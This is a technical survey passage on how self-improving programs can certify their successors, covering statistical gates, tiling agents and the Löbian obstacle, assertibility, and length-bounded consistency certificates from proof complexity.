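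The number of test cases depends mainly on the size of the improvement. Suppose a change raises the supplier's success rate by two percentage points, and the parent wants a 90% chance of detecting this. Wu and colleagues give a bound for a simple test, by which about 59,000 paired comparisons are enough if this is the first test and about 126,000 if it is the hundredth. Both numbers are four times as large for an improvement of one percentage point. More efficient tests may need fewer comparisons.

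Their main experiment uses a program for numerical integration with seven possible settings, so the true effect of every change is known. At one of the two accuracy levels tested, a rule that adopted any change that looked better in eight quick comparisons made at least one mistake in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Adopting a change that made no difference counted as a mistake, as did adopting a harmful one. The theorem limits the share of runs with a mistake to 5% for the statistical gate. In a trial on ImageNet-100, an image-classification benchmark, the system adopted one retrained model and rejected the next. This shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are far too few to check its error rate.

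The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported a gain of 5.51 percentage points on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark. A revised version, which compares matched runs, reduces the gain to 1.538 points. It also no longer counts two other results, on CIFAR-10 and a lunar-landing simulation, as certified improvements, because the published bounds do not support them. The theorem still stands, but errors in the underlying calculation can make a certificate unreliable.

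Wu and colleagues describe two related systems from 2026. Sengupta's SEA, released in July, builds a similar error budget into a larger agent architecture. It does not prove that the combination remains safe when the agent's changes alter the conditions under which it is tested. Safe Harness, which Cai and colleagues released in September, gives guarantees for runs of limited length. It also distinguishes whether improvement might stall because the system proposes too few good changes or because it has too little data to certify them.

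The statistical gate avoids the problem with reflection by keeping the verifier fixed. The system can change its model, its training procedure or its task code, but not the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. A change to the verifier needs a separate argument, which the existing certificates do not provide. Schmidhuber's machine has no protected part, and he regards this as one of its main advantages.

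## Tiling agents: successors that reason in the same theory

A fixed verifier leaves open whether a program could replace all of itself, including the verifier, and still prove the replacement trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the simplest case, in which the successor follows the same rule as its parent and writes its proofs in the same theory. They called a design tiling if its agents approve successors of the same design, which approve theirs in turn, like identical tiles spreading across a floor. Their 2013 draft paper, which Yudkowsky introduced online in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, shows that the most straightforward design does not tile.

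### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent has a goal G, such as "no composite number is ever released". It performs an action only if T proves that the action achieves G. If Act₁(a) means "the parent performs action a", the rule is:

The parent performs a only if T ⊢ Act₁(a) → G.

The successor has the same rule, with Act₂ in place of Act₁. Building the successor is itself an action, s, so the parent needs a proof in T of Act₁(s) → G. The natural proof has five lines:

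1. Act₁(s) → ∃b Act₂(b). If the parent builds the successor, the successor will perform some action b.
2. ∀b (Act₂(b) → □(Act₂(b) → G)). The successor's code ensures that it acts only on a proof in T.
3. Act₁(s) → ∃b (Act₂(b) ∧ □(Act₂(b) → G)). This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. ∀b (□(Act₂(b) → G) → (Act₂(b) → G)). If T proves that an action achieves the goal, then it does.
5. Act₁(s) → G. This follows from lines 3 and 4.

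Weaver (2013) points out in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* that line 1 is easy to secure if the successor has a slow but certain method to fall back on. Line 2 only requires reading the successor's code. Line 4 is the reflection principle for T, restricted to sentences about the successor's actions, and the parent has to prove it inside T.

By Löb's theorem, T proves line 4 for a particular b only if it already proves Act₂(b) → G. The parent would therefore have to check every possible action in advance, which building a more capable successor was meant to avoid. For the supplier, line 4 amounts to "if T proves that n is prime, then n is prime", for every n. A consistent T can't prove this when n is a composite number such as 91, so it can't prove the statement for every n.

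The parent may still be able to prove line 5 another way in special cases, for example by showing that G will hold whatever the successor does. But it has no general way to approve a successor just like itself.

### Weaker theories at every handover

The parent can avoid the problem by reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ together with every instance of "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₃ can prove line 4 for a successor that reasons in T₂. If PA is sound, so are all of these theories.

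Each handover uses up one level. If the first agent reasons in T₃, its successors reason in T₂, T₁ and T₀. The agent in T₀ cannot approve even a successor that reasons in PA, so a chain that starts with n levels ends after n handovers. A program that started with a million levels and rewrote itself once a minute would use them up in 694 days.

The sequence of successors still ends if the first agent starts at an infinite level. A theory that contains every Tₙ can prove the reflection principle for each of them, but not for itself. An agent using it has to choose a successor at a particular level, such as T₅₀₀, and only finitely many levels remain below it. Logicians can define higher infinite levels, but every descending sequence of levels is still finite.

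Every level contains PA, so the supplier does not get worse at ordinary arithmetic. It does lose a few theorems, such as the consistency of the level below, and it gradually loses the ability to approve successors, which is odd for a program that is meant to improve.

### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox is a test that a chain with no bottom has to pass. In such a chain, which might seem better than one that ends, every theory proves the reflection principle for the next one.

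Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a button at least once, on any day. A new agent takes over each day. It leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. The agent on day n reasons in a theory Uₙ, which proves the reflection principle for Uₙ₊₁. It can argue as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it presses the button, a later agent has pressed it.
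3. If it leaves the button alone, then Uₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after it will press the button. By the reflection principle, one will.
4. Either way, a later agent presses the button, so today's agent can leave it alone.

The same argument applies every day. If each agent has enough time to find it, no agent ever presses the button, and every theory in the chain has proved something false.

The finite countdown passes the test because the agent in T₀ cannot take step 3, so it presses the button. A repair that removes the countdown must therefore either stop agents from taking step 3 in full or let them sometimes prove false statements.

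### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which the agents' theories do not decline to a last level. One is an infinite descending sequence of theories. It can use a statement that most mathematicians believe but that PA can't prove, such as the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let Uₙ be PA together with every instance of this scheme:

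Con_ZFC(n) → (if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

Here Con_ZFC(n) is the finite consistency statement for ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove this statement for each particular n. So Uₙ proves the reflection principle for Uₙ₊₁, and the sequence goes on forever.

These theories stay consistent because none of them can rule out a contradiction in ZFC at some enormous length m. If there were one, the condition would fail from m onwards, and the sequence would be an ordinary finite countdown ending at Uₘ.

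The theories are not sound. They fail the button test because each proves that a later agent will press the button. An argument from Löb's theorem also shows that every Uₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which is presumably false. A supplier using Uₙ would still never release a composite number, but it might start a search that never ends.

The other construction, parametric polymorphism, is due to Benya Fallenstein. All the agents use one theory, T_κ, whose language has a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. For every formula φ(x) it has the axiom:

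If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So T_κ can rely on its own proofs, but it loses one step each time. Suppose each agent acts only if T_κ proves that no composite number will be released in the next κ steps. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the parent checks its own next step directly. The successor will act only on a proof that the κ steps after that are safe, and the axiom lets the parent conclude from such a proof that κ − 1 of them are. Adding the parent's own step gives the κ safe steps it needs. Parent and successor use the same theory and the same rule, so this design tiles.

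T_κ is sound whichever natural number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms have no content. If everything T_κ proves is true for one value of κ, the axioms are true for the next value. Anyone who accepts this argument can set κ to a million and conclude that the chain is safe for a million steps.

The agents cannot reach that conclusion inside T_κ, which cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would have the reflection principle for every sentence that does not mention κ, and Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent. This is also why the design passes the button test. An agent that considers leaving the button to its successor can prove only that somebody will press it if κ is large enough, so it presses the button itself. But an agent can never leave an open-ended task to a successor, even one that would certainly do it. The method is better suited to goals that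 apply at every step, such as never releasing a composite.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver calls the two constructions clever but finds that they have "a nonstandard flavor". His own proposal starts with a simpler problem. A machine builds an assistant that reasons in T and reports when it has proved A, a sentence that would permit the machine to act. The machine can't act on the report, because it can't infer A from "T proves A". It has to get the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows what the result will be. The same problem can arise in the machine's own reasoning when it has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is too long to write out.

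One remedy is to let "T proves A" permit whatever A permits. This fails when T can prove "for every n, T proves A(n)" but can't prove "for every n, A(n)". For example, let A(n) be "n does not encode a T-proof of a contradiction". If n encodes no such proof, T can verify that by calculation. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So T proves that each A(n) is provable, but "for every n, A(n)" states that T is consistent, which T can't prove. The remedy also fails if the machine proves only "A, or T proves A".

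Deleting references to provability is worse. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Deleting the two references to proof leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver instead adds a predicate for assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, whether or not a particular theory contains a proof. With W(φ) for "φ is assertible", the main axioms are:

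- φ → W(φ): whatever holds is assertible.
- W(φ → ψ) → (W(φ) → W(ψ)): assertibility carries over from premises to conclusions.
- If W(φ(n)) for every n, then W("for every n, φ(n)"), and similar rules cover "and" and "or".
- Every other axiom of the system is assertible.

Weaver deliberately omits the axiom W(φ) → φ, because accepting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including any that relied on the axiom itself. Weaver also gives up the law that every sentence is either true or false where W is involved. Both restrictions are necessary because the language contains a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, it is assertible by the first axiom and not assertible by its own meaning, so the system proves that L is false. If the system also had W(L) → L, it could then prove that L is not assertible, which is L again, a contradiction.

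The system can now prove that every line of its own proofs is assertible, because the axioms are assertible and the inference rule preserves assertibility. It therefore proves □φ → W(φ) for every sentence φ, where □ now means provable in the enlarged system. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, though it can't prove the consistency itself. Weaver shows that if T is sound, the enlarged system proves no false statement of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible.

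He then lets W(A) permit any action that A permits. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine concludes that A is assertible and acts. If the machine proves that every A(n) is provable, it can conclude that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

A successor acts rather than only supplying proofs as an assistant does, so the parent has to approve everything it might do. Weaver's cautious suggestion is to let the second agent think but not act. For successors that do act, he uses repeated assertibility. Agent i may perform b if it proves that b makes G assertible κᵢ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that G holds. Each agent needs one more level of assertibility than its successor, so κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. The parent can prove that its successor's actions make G assertible κ₂ times over, and relying on the successor's proof adds one more level, which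 gives κ₁.

Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so the κ's are nonstandard quantities that satisfy any finite number of these equations as ordinary numbers would. An agent that approves a successor this way therefore proves only that G is assertible some indefinite number of times over, not G itself. Weaver does not discuss the procrastination paradox, and his agents fail the button test. Tomorrow's agent either presses the button or has a proof with one W fewer, so today's agent can always prove what it needs in order to wait. Weaver thinks the problem, as posed, probably has no standard solution.

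### A bot that accepts chocolate

A more recent approach keeps T as it is and changes what the parent has to prove. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) poses a puzzle about a program that is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. The program should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but every successor in any chain must also take the chocolate.

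A program X is good if, in every finite chain that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next, every program takes the chocolate. Equivalently, X takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious bot takes the chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good.

If T is sound, this bot is good. But to accept a copy of itself, it needs a proof in T of:

For every Y, if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good.

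One possible Y is a program that refuses chocolate. T can prove that this Y is not good, so Löb's theorem applies as it did to the number 91. If T proved the statement above, it would also prove that this Y is good, and T would be inconsistent. The bot therefore rejects its own copy.

Payor changes the definition. Call X good* if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is good*. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about what T proves, and the method by which a program can contain its own source code makes this legitimate. The new bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good*. For this bot to be good*, the following has to hold:

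For every Y, if T proves that Y is good*, then T proves that Y is good*.

This is trivial to prove in T, so the bot accepts its copy. The parent only has to prove that there will be a proof whenever a successor is accepted, and no longer that all future proofs will be correct. The new bot also accepts the old bot and every successor that the old bot accepts.

Löb's theorem makes all solutions of this self-referential definition provably equivalent. A reader had objected that such definitions usually have many solutions, so a bot might reject bots built on a different one, but withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

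The new definition still depends on soundness. To get from "good*" to actual chocolate, the person who builds the first bot has to follow the chain and assume at each link that what T proves is true. The bots never have to prove that assumption.

The new bot also still rejects some successors that it should accept. One such successor takes the chocolate and accepts Y whenever T proves that T proves that Y is good*. If T is sound, this successor accepts exactly the same programs as the new bot. But to approve it, the parent would have to show in T that whenever T proves that a proof exists, the proof does exist. This is the reflection principle again, which the parent can't prove in general. Payor notes that trust in proofs of limited length would be enough to handle this example.

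Payor describes the change as brittle and tailored to the problem, and credits the idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier. The change depends on every bot having to take the chocolate itself. Suppose instead that a program counts as good* if it presses a button or hands over to a program that T proves is good*. A program that only hands over to a copy of itself is then good* exactly when T proves that it is. By Löb's theorem, T proves that the program is good*, so it is approved even though it never presses the button.

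### Acting on proofs without proving them trustworthy

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers argues that the difficulty comes from a poor model of reasoning. An agent that acts on proofs in T already relies on T being sound. This is a belief about how T's symbols relate to the world, and it doesn't have to be a theorem of T. When another program supplies a proof in T, the agent can expect the conclusion to hold for the same reason it expects its own to hold. Rogers accepts Löb's theorem and the results that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff derive from it, but denies that an agent needs to prove its reasoning sound to trust another agent that reasons the same way.

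Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, replied in the comments that Rogers had not described a different agent. Adding the belief that T is sound as an axiom produces a stronger theory, which supports trust in agents that use T but not in agents that use the stronger theory. If the belief is not an axiom, some other part of the agent's design must use it, or the agent will behave exactly as before. Demski also said that the obstacle concerns proofs the successor has not yet found, and that nobody disputes an agent's ability to accept a proof it already has.

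Rogers is right about assistants that hand over their proofs, since each conclusion can then be certified separately (per-conclusion certification). For a successor that acts alone, a programmer can make crude use of the belief by giving the parent a fixed rule to approve any program that acts only on proofs in T. The parent could then hand over control without a proof of soundness. But the assurance would come from the programmer, and the parent would have no grounds for judging a successor that used a different theory or a better kind of evidence.

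### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who had worked on program verification, doubted that real systems would ever run into the obstacle. In an online exchange with Fallenstein soon after the draft appeared, he observed that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without solving it, and that software engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable.

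He also sketched an alternative. To replace its routine for choosing actions, a program could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every transition between groups that might occur under the new routine. Questions about such a finite list are decidable. The method can't verify every good routine, but the program can restrict its proposals to routines that are easy to verify.

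Fallenstein answered that undecidability was not the issue. The obstacle prevents an AI from approving even a trivial rewrite of itself if the argument for the rewrite is that the new version will act only on proofs. The designer of the first AI could not analyse the millionth one in detail, because a far more capable predecessor would have designed it on principles that the first designer does not understand. The designer would need a general argument that each AI builds only safe successors, and the first AI would need to be able to reason this way too.

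The number of rewrites also matters for the comparison with people. Fallenstein imagined a person, running as a computer program, who tries to become superintelligent through about a billion small changes to their own mind. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious harm, about a thousand changes would be harmful. To keep the total risk to 1%, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion, and Fallenstein knew of no way to get it that low without formal proof. Yudkowsky gives the same reason for preferring proofs to tests when a rewrite could be catastrophic. If the axioms are true, a proof does not add a new, independent risk at every step.

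Steinhardt wanted a concrete example of a system that would run into the problem. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody could write down a general AI that worked in the real world. Steinhardt thought researchers should use less naive verification methods rather than build a new branch of logic around a naive method that fails. Paul Christiano had worked on a probabilistic way around the obstacle. He agreed that Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, had overstated the importance of his result, but pointed out that nobody had a formal account of an agent reasoning that its decisions are good because its beliefs match reality.

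Steinhardt's method seems the better choice for a successor whose later behaviour someone can describe in a finite model. It does not help with a successor that will redesign itself in unforeseen ways, which is the case Fallenstein had in mind. The recent self-improving systems that use benchmarks or statistical tests don't show which method is better, because none of them requires a program to prove that its successor's proofs are correct.

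Yudkowsky concedes that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compares it to describing a machine that would play perfect chess with infinite computing power. Such a description is a long way from Deep Blue, but someone who could not give it would be confused about what playing chess involves. One commenter objected that there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant.

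The comparison with chess also applies to computing time, because none of these constructions limits the search for proofs. An agent may act once T proves the right sentence, even if the proof is too long for any computer to store. Payor's bot has a guarantee that every successor it accepts will come with a proof, but no information about that proof's length. Yudkowsky says that he and Herreshoff had no good version for agents with limited resources. Such an agent can't consider every option to find the best, and he thinks that accepting any option that is good enough is too weak a standard. He also considers Schmidhuber's rule for switching programs underspecified.

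## Certifying all reasoning up to a fixed length

Unlike the tiling agents, a real successor has finite memory and limited time to act. Suppose the prime supplier discards any proof longer than n symbols. The parent then needs a guarantee only for proofs up to that length. The natural starting point is the finite consistency statement Con_T(n), which a consistent T can prove for each particular n. Its usefulness to the parent depends on how long the proofs of Con_T(n) are.

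### Bounds on the length of the certificate

The crude proof of Con_T(n) goes through every string of up to n symbols, and its length grows exponentially with n. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that no T-proof of Con_T(n) can be shorter than n^ε, for some ε > 0 that depends on T, and asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist. They do for many theories. Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, who found the first such proofs in the 1980s, surveys the known bounds:

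| Shortest T-proof of Con_T(n) | Conditions |
|---|---|
| At least n^ε | T is consistent, contains some basic arithmetic, and a program can recognise its axioms in polynomial time |
| At most a fixed power of n | T is sequential and has finitely many axioms, or is PA or ZF set theory |
| At least a constant times n/log² n | Proofs may use Rosser's C-rule |
| At most a constant times n | Proofs may use the C-rule, and T is sequential with finitely many axioms |

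A theory is sequential if it can code any finite sequence of its objects. Even very weak theories of arithmetic can do this. The C-rule lets a proof go from "some x has property φ" to "c has property φ", where c is a new name. Later lines can mention c without repeating φ, which saves symbols.

The parent also has to produce the certificate. Pudlák (2020) notes in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* that a program can construct T's proofs of Con_T(n) in polynomial time. The parent can therefore generate a certificate with a known algorithm instead of searching for one.

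### Why short certificates exist

The usual way to show that a theory is consistent is to show that its axioms are true, that its rules lead only from truths to truths, and that 0 = S0 is false. T can't do this for itself in general because, as Alfred Tarski proved, no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for all its own formulas.

But a proof of n symbols contains no formula longer than n symbols, and T can define truth for formulas up to a fixed size. The short proof uses such a partial truth definition:

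1. Define "true" for formulas of at most n symbols, following their structure. "A and B" is true if both parts are, and "for every x, A" is true if A is true for each value of x.
2. Prove that every axiom of at most n symbols is true in this sense.
3. Prove that each rule of inference leads from true lines to a true line.
4. Conclude that every line of a proof of at most n symbols is true. Since 0 = S0 is not true, no such proof ends with it.

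The hard part is keeping all this short. The definition for complex formulas refers to the definition for simpler ones. If it did so twice at each stage, its length would double each time. Logicians avoid this by rewriting the definition so that it refers to the previous stage only once.

Step 2 needs only one induction axiom, the one for the partial truth definition itself, to cover induction for every formula within the size limit. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula, but they don't need separate arguments.

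In PA, step 4 is an induction over the lines of the proof, so it works for any number of lines. The same construction therefore covers proofs of any total length, as long as no line has more than n symbols. A supplier could write billions of short lines and stay within a modest certificate. The certificate would no longer cover its reasoning once it used longer formulas, and it would need one of these, the partial truth definition, to certify a successor with the same limit.

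### Why they cannot be much shorter

Friedman's lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument. For each n there is a sentence δ(n) equivalent to "δ(n) has no T-proof of n symbols or fewer".

1. Suppose δ(n) had such a proof. T could confirm this by checking the proof, and would thereby prove that δ(n) is false. T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, δ(n) is true and all its proofs are longer than n symbols.
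2. The check in step 1 takes a number of symbols polynomial in n. Say that the whole contradiction fits into n³ symbols. Then T can prove, quite briefly, that Con_T(n³) implies δ(n).
3. If Con_T(n³) had a proof much shorter than n symbols, T could combine it with this brief argument and prove δ(n) in fewer than n symbols, which step 1 rules out.

With these numbers, a proof of Con_T(m) needs at least roughly m^(1/3) symbols. This lower bound rises if T can check its own proofs more efficiently.

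As Pudlák points out, this gives another proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proved Con(T), it could derive each Con_T(n) by substituting the number n, and the proof would need only about as many symbols as n has digits. For large n, that is far below the lower bound of n^ε.

### What "polynomial" measures

The certificate's length is polynomial in n, the length of the reasoning it covers. The statement it proves is much shorter because it contains n written in digits, and a trillion has only 13. The certificate's length is therefore exponential in the number of digits in n. Under a linear bound, each extra digit multiplies both n and the certificate's length by ten.

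The table assumes, for illustration, that the certificate has exactly n symbols or exactly √n symbols. The last column gives the number of strings of length n in a language with 50 symbols, all of which the crude proof would have to list.

| Length covered, n | Certificate if √n | Certificate if n | Strings to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 1 million | about 10^(1.7 million) |
| 10⁹ | about 32,000 | 1 billion | about 10^(1.7 billion) |
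| 10¹² | 1 million | 1 trillion | about 10^(1.7 trillion) |

A checker that reads ten million symbols a second would finish a trillion-symbol certificate in 28 hours. The square-root column is optimistic. Friedman's bound alone does not rule it out, but the n/log² n bound rules it out for proofs with the C-rule once n is large enough. If certificate length grew as a higher power of n, certificates would be much longer than in either column. With a quadratic bound, a certificate covering proofs of a billion symbols would take 10¹⁸ symbols, and the same checker would need about 3,000 years to read it.

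A certificate can be useful even if it is longer than the proofs it covers. If it is 100 times as long as the longest of them, checking it takes about as much computing time as checking 100 proofs of that length. After that, the parent does not have to check any proof within the limit, however many the successor produces. The limit applies to each proof separately, but the length of a proof that relies on earlier results includes the full proofs of those results.

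### From consistency to trust

For numbers that the supplier releases, finite consistency is almost enough, because a proof that a composite number is prime becomes a contradiction once the multiplication is added, at little extra length. But Con_T(n), like full consistency, doesn't protect the supplier from false claims that a search will succeed. For that the parent needs the bounded reflection principle:

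If T proves φ in n symbols or fewer, then φ.

The partial truth definition already provides this, since T can use it to show that every line of a short proof is true, including the last. T must then derive φ itself from "φ is true", in the defined sense, which takes a number of steps polynomial in the length of φ. Theories such as PA can therefore prove bounded reflection for φ in polynomially many steps, whether or not φ is provable or even true. One certificate can cover all sentences of up to n symbols. Payor thought this kind of trust would be enough for the successor that his bot wrongly rejects.

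A second derivation follows the proof of Löb's theorem and shows why the obstacle disappears. If T + ¬φ also meets the conditions for short certificates, it can prove that it has no contradiction of length up to a little more than n symbols. A T-proof of φ in at most n symbols would give such a contradiction, so T + ¬φ proves that no such T-proof exists. T therefore proves that if φ has a T-proof of at most n symbols, then φ is true, which is bounded reflection for φ. In the unbounded case, T + ¬φ would have to prove its own full consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would then be inconsistent.

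A parent can now approve a successor that reasons in the same theory but acts only on proofs of up to n symbols. To approve a successor of its own, that program must prove the next one safe in at most n symbols. Suppose certificates are ten times as long as the proofs they cover. A program with a limit of 10¹² symbols can then approve one with a limit just under 10¹¹, and after six handovers the limit is below a million. Passing on the original certificate as a theorem doesn't help, because a proof that uses it is longer than n symbols when written out in full. The known lower bounds do not show that this decline is unavoidable, since they allow certificates somewhat shorter than n symbols, but the upper bounds do not guarantee certificates that short.

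### Successors with stronger axioms

A more capable successor might also use more axioms. In the simplest case, the parent reasons in T and the successor reasons in T + Con(T). The argument using the partial truth definition then fails at step 2, because the parent would have to prove that the new axiom, Con(T), is true.

If T is sound, T + Con(T) is consistent, so the parent can still check every string up to length n and find no proof of a contradiction. This takes exponentially many steps in n. Pudlák knows of no method that avoids this, and conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of finite consistency for T + Con(T). More generally, he conjectures that for every theory S there is a consistent theory T such that the lengths of the S-proofs of Con_T(n) are not bounded by any polynomial in n. Pudlák sees this as the proper finite counterpart of Gödel's theorem, which he thinks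 matters because it implies that no theory can prove the consistency of all the others.

If every theory T could cover T + Con(T) with proofs of length polynomial in n, then T + Con(T) could cover the next theory up, which adds the consistency of T + Con(T). Pudlák shows that T could then cover that theory too, still with proofs of polynomial length. The same would hold for any fixed number of levels, although the power of n could rise with each level.

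Chow considers a sceptic who trusts only a weak theory and wants to know whether PA is consistent. If the conjecture is true, any proof that someone could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she might reasonably keep looking for longer contradictions. A parent with a much stronger successor would be in the same position. It could adopt the successor's axioms, which would make short certificates possible again, but it would then need a basis other than T for trusting those axioms.

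The conjecture would also imply that some theories have no short proofs that even their own reasoning is free of contradictions up to a fixed length. Pudlák constructs one by adding infinitely many true axioms to a given theory. Each axiom states that a particular string is not a proof of a contradiction in a stronger theory. A designer would have little reason to choose such a theory, but the example shows why the upper bounds have conditions on the form of the axioms.

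### A slightly stronger successor can be cheap

Adding axioms does not always make certificates long. Pavel Hrubeš found that for any sequential theory S with finitely many axioms, there is a true sentence that S cannot prove, but S has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S plus that sentence. His sentence is artificial and self-referential.

Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, give a more natural example for PA. PA's induction axioms come in levels, according to how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the formulas. The theory IΣₓ contains the levels up to x, and Con(PA) amounts to the claim that IΣₓ is consistent for every x. Slow consistency, written Con*(PA), is a weaker claim:

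For every x, if F(x) exists, then IΣₓ is consistent.

F grows so fast that PA can't prove that its computation finishes for every x. It belongs to a hierarchy in which each function applies the previous one repeatedly. The first three functions turn 3 into 4, 7 and 63, and the fourth turns it into a number with far too many digits to write down. F comes after this whole numbered sequence and many more functions beyond it. One can think of Con*(PA) as the consistency of PA with its axioms read out extremely slowly, so that level x arrives only at step F(x).

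PA can't prove the slow consistency statement Con*(PA), so a successor that has it as an axiom is stronger than one that reasons in PA alone. It is still weaker than one that has Con(PA) as an axiom, because PA + Con*(PA) can't prove Con(PA). Freund and Pakhomov show that, for each n, PA can prove that no proof of up to n symbols in PA + Con*(PA) ends in a contradiction, and that the length of PA's proof is polynomial in n. They first show, in a weak part of PA, that there is no such contradiction if F(n) exists. They then show that PA has a polynomial-length proof that F(n) exists for each particular n, even though F(n) is extremely large.

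They also cover a stronger axiom, a slow form of reflection, which lets the successor prove that certain programs always halt when PA cannot. So a parent can certify, in little computing time, the consistency up to length n of a successor whose theory is stronger in a way that affects what it can compute. But the first step of the argument fails if ordinary consistency replaces slow consistency, so this method can't refute Pudlák's conjecture.

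### Why the conjecture is hard to prove

The computing time needed to certify stronger theories is closely tied to a question about propositional logic. A tautology is a formula built with "and", "or" and "not" that is true whatever truth values its variables have. A proof system for tautologies is any form of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, as long as every tautology has such evidence and no other formula does. A proof system is length-optimal if, for each other system, there is a fixed power such that any formula with a proof of n symbols in the other system has a proof of at most about that power of n in this one.

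Jan Krajíček and Pudlák proved that a length-optimal proof system exists if and only if the general form of the conjecture is false. For one direction, suppose a theory S can certify every consistent theory with proofs of polynomial length. Take any proof system Q, and let T be a theory that includes the true statement that Q is reliable. Given a Q-proof of a formula, T can prove that the formula is a tautology, and S can verify that T has proved this. If the formula were false for some choice of truth values, T could also prove this by a short calculation. T would then prove a contradiction, which the certificate for T rules out. S therefore also proves that the formula is a tautology, with a proof of polynomial length, so S-proofs form a length-optimal system.

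If P equalled NP, a program could recognise tautologies in polynomial time. Each tautology could then serve as its own proof, and this proof system would be length-optimal, so the conjecture would be false. A proof of the conjecture would therefore show that P is not equal to NP, and also the stronger result that no proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies. Freund and Pakhomov note that the same consequences would follow from proving that T has no short certificates for T + Con(T), so this question unsurprisingly remains open.

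Pudlák argues for the conjecture informally and acknowledges that it lacks formal evidence. Proof systems that allow richer formulas usually seem to have shorter proofs, and in a few weak cases mathematicians have proved that they do. Since there appears to be no limit to how rich the formulas can become, he expects no limit to how much proofs can be shortened. Nobody knows a general method by which a parent could certify much stronger theories in little computing time, and there are reasonable grounds to doubt that one exists.

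### When Löb's theorem returns

The certificates so far use a separate proof for each n. A parent might prefer a single proof that covers a successor at every length limit. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for this situation, and the journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019).

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a computable length limit that increases with k. Suppose that, for some k₁, T proves:

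For every k > k₁, if T proves p(k) in f(k) symbols or fewer, then p(k).

Then there is some k₂ such that T proves p(k) for every k > k₂, provided that

f(k) ≻ ℰ(O(lg k)).

Here lg k is the base-2 logarithm of k, roughly the number of binary digits in k. The proof expansion function ℰ gives the number of symbols that T needs to prove that a proof of a given length exists, when there is one. The condition requires f(k) to grow faster than ℰ(c × lg k) for every constant c. For the theories that Pudlák considers, T can verify a given proof using a number of symbols polynomial in the proof's length. If ℰ(m) is about m³, for example, f(k) has to grow faster than the cube of the number of binary digits in k.

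The proof follows Löb's, but keeps track of lengths:

1. Choose a smaller limit g(k), and construct a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if T proves ψ(k) in g(k) symbols or fewer, then p(k)".
2. Suppose T does prove ψ(k) within g(k) symbols. T can then also prove that such a proof exists, in about ℰ(g(k)) symbols, and the two results together give p(k). If all this fits into f(k) symbols, the assumption of the theorem yields p(k). So T has proved ψ(k) for every sufficiently large k.
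3. This is one proof for all large k. To get ψ(k) for a particular k, T only has to substitute the number, which takes a constant multiple of lg k symbols. If g(k) grows faster than that, ψ(k) eventually has a proof within its own limit. T can verify this too, and p(k) follows.

Step 3 requires g(k) to outgrow any multiple of lg k, and step 2 requires f(k) to be large enough to accommodate ℰ(g(k)). Together these requirements give the growth condition. It is weak because a proof about k usually has to mention k, and writing k already takes about lg k symbols.

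Suppose the supplier may use up to d⁴ symbols to prove that a d-digit number is prime, and that ℰ(m) is about m³. This limit satisfies the condition. If T had a single proof that every number the supplier releases is prime, it would also prove that every sufficiently large number is prime, which is false. The obstacle therefore returns when the length limit grows with the task.

The parent can avoid it by setting a maximum. If the supplier handles numbers of at most 300 digits, no proof exceeds 300⁴, or 8.1 billion, symbols. Under the assumed linear bound, a certificate of about the same length would cover all of these proofs, and the checker that reads ten million symbols a second would check it in about 14 minutes. Critch's theorem does not prevent this, because the certificate is long and applies to only one limit.

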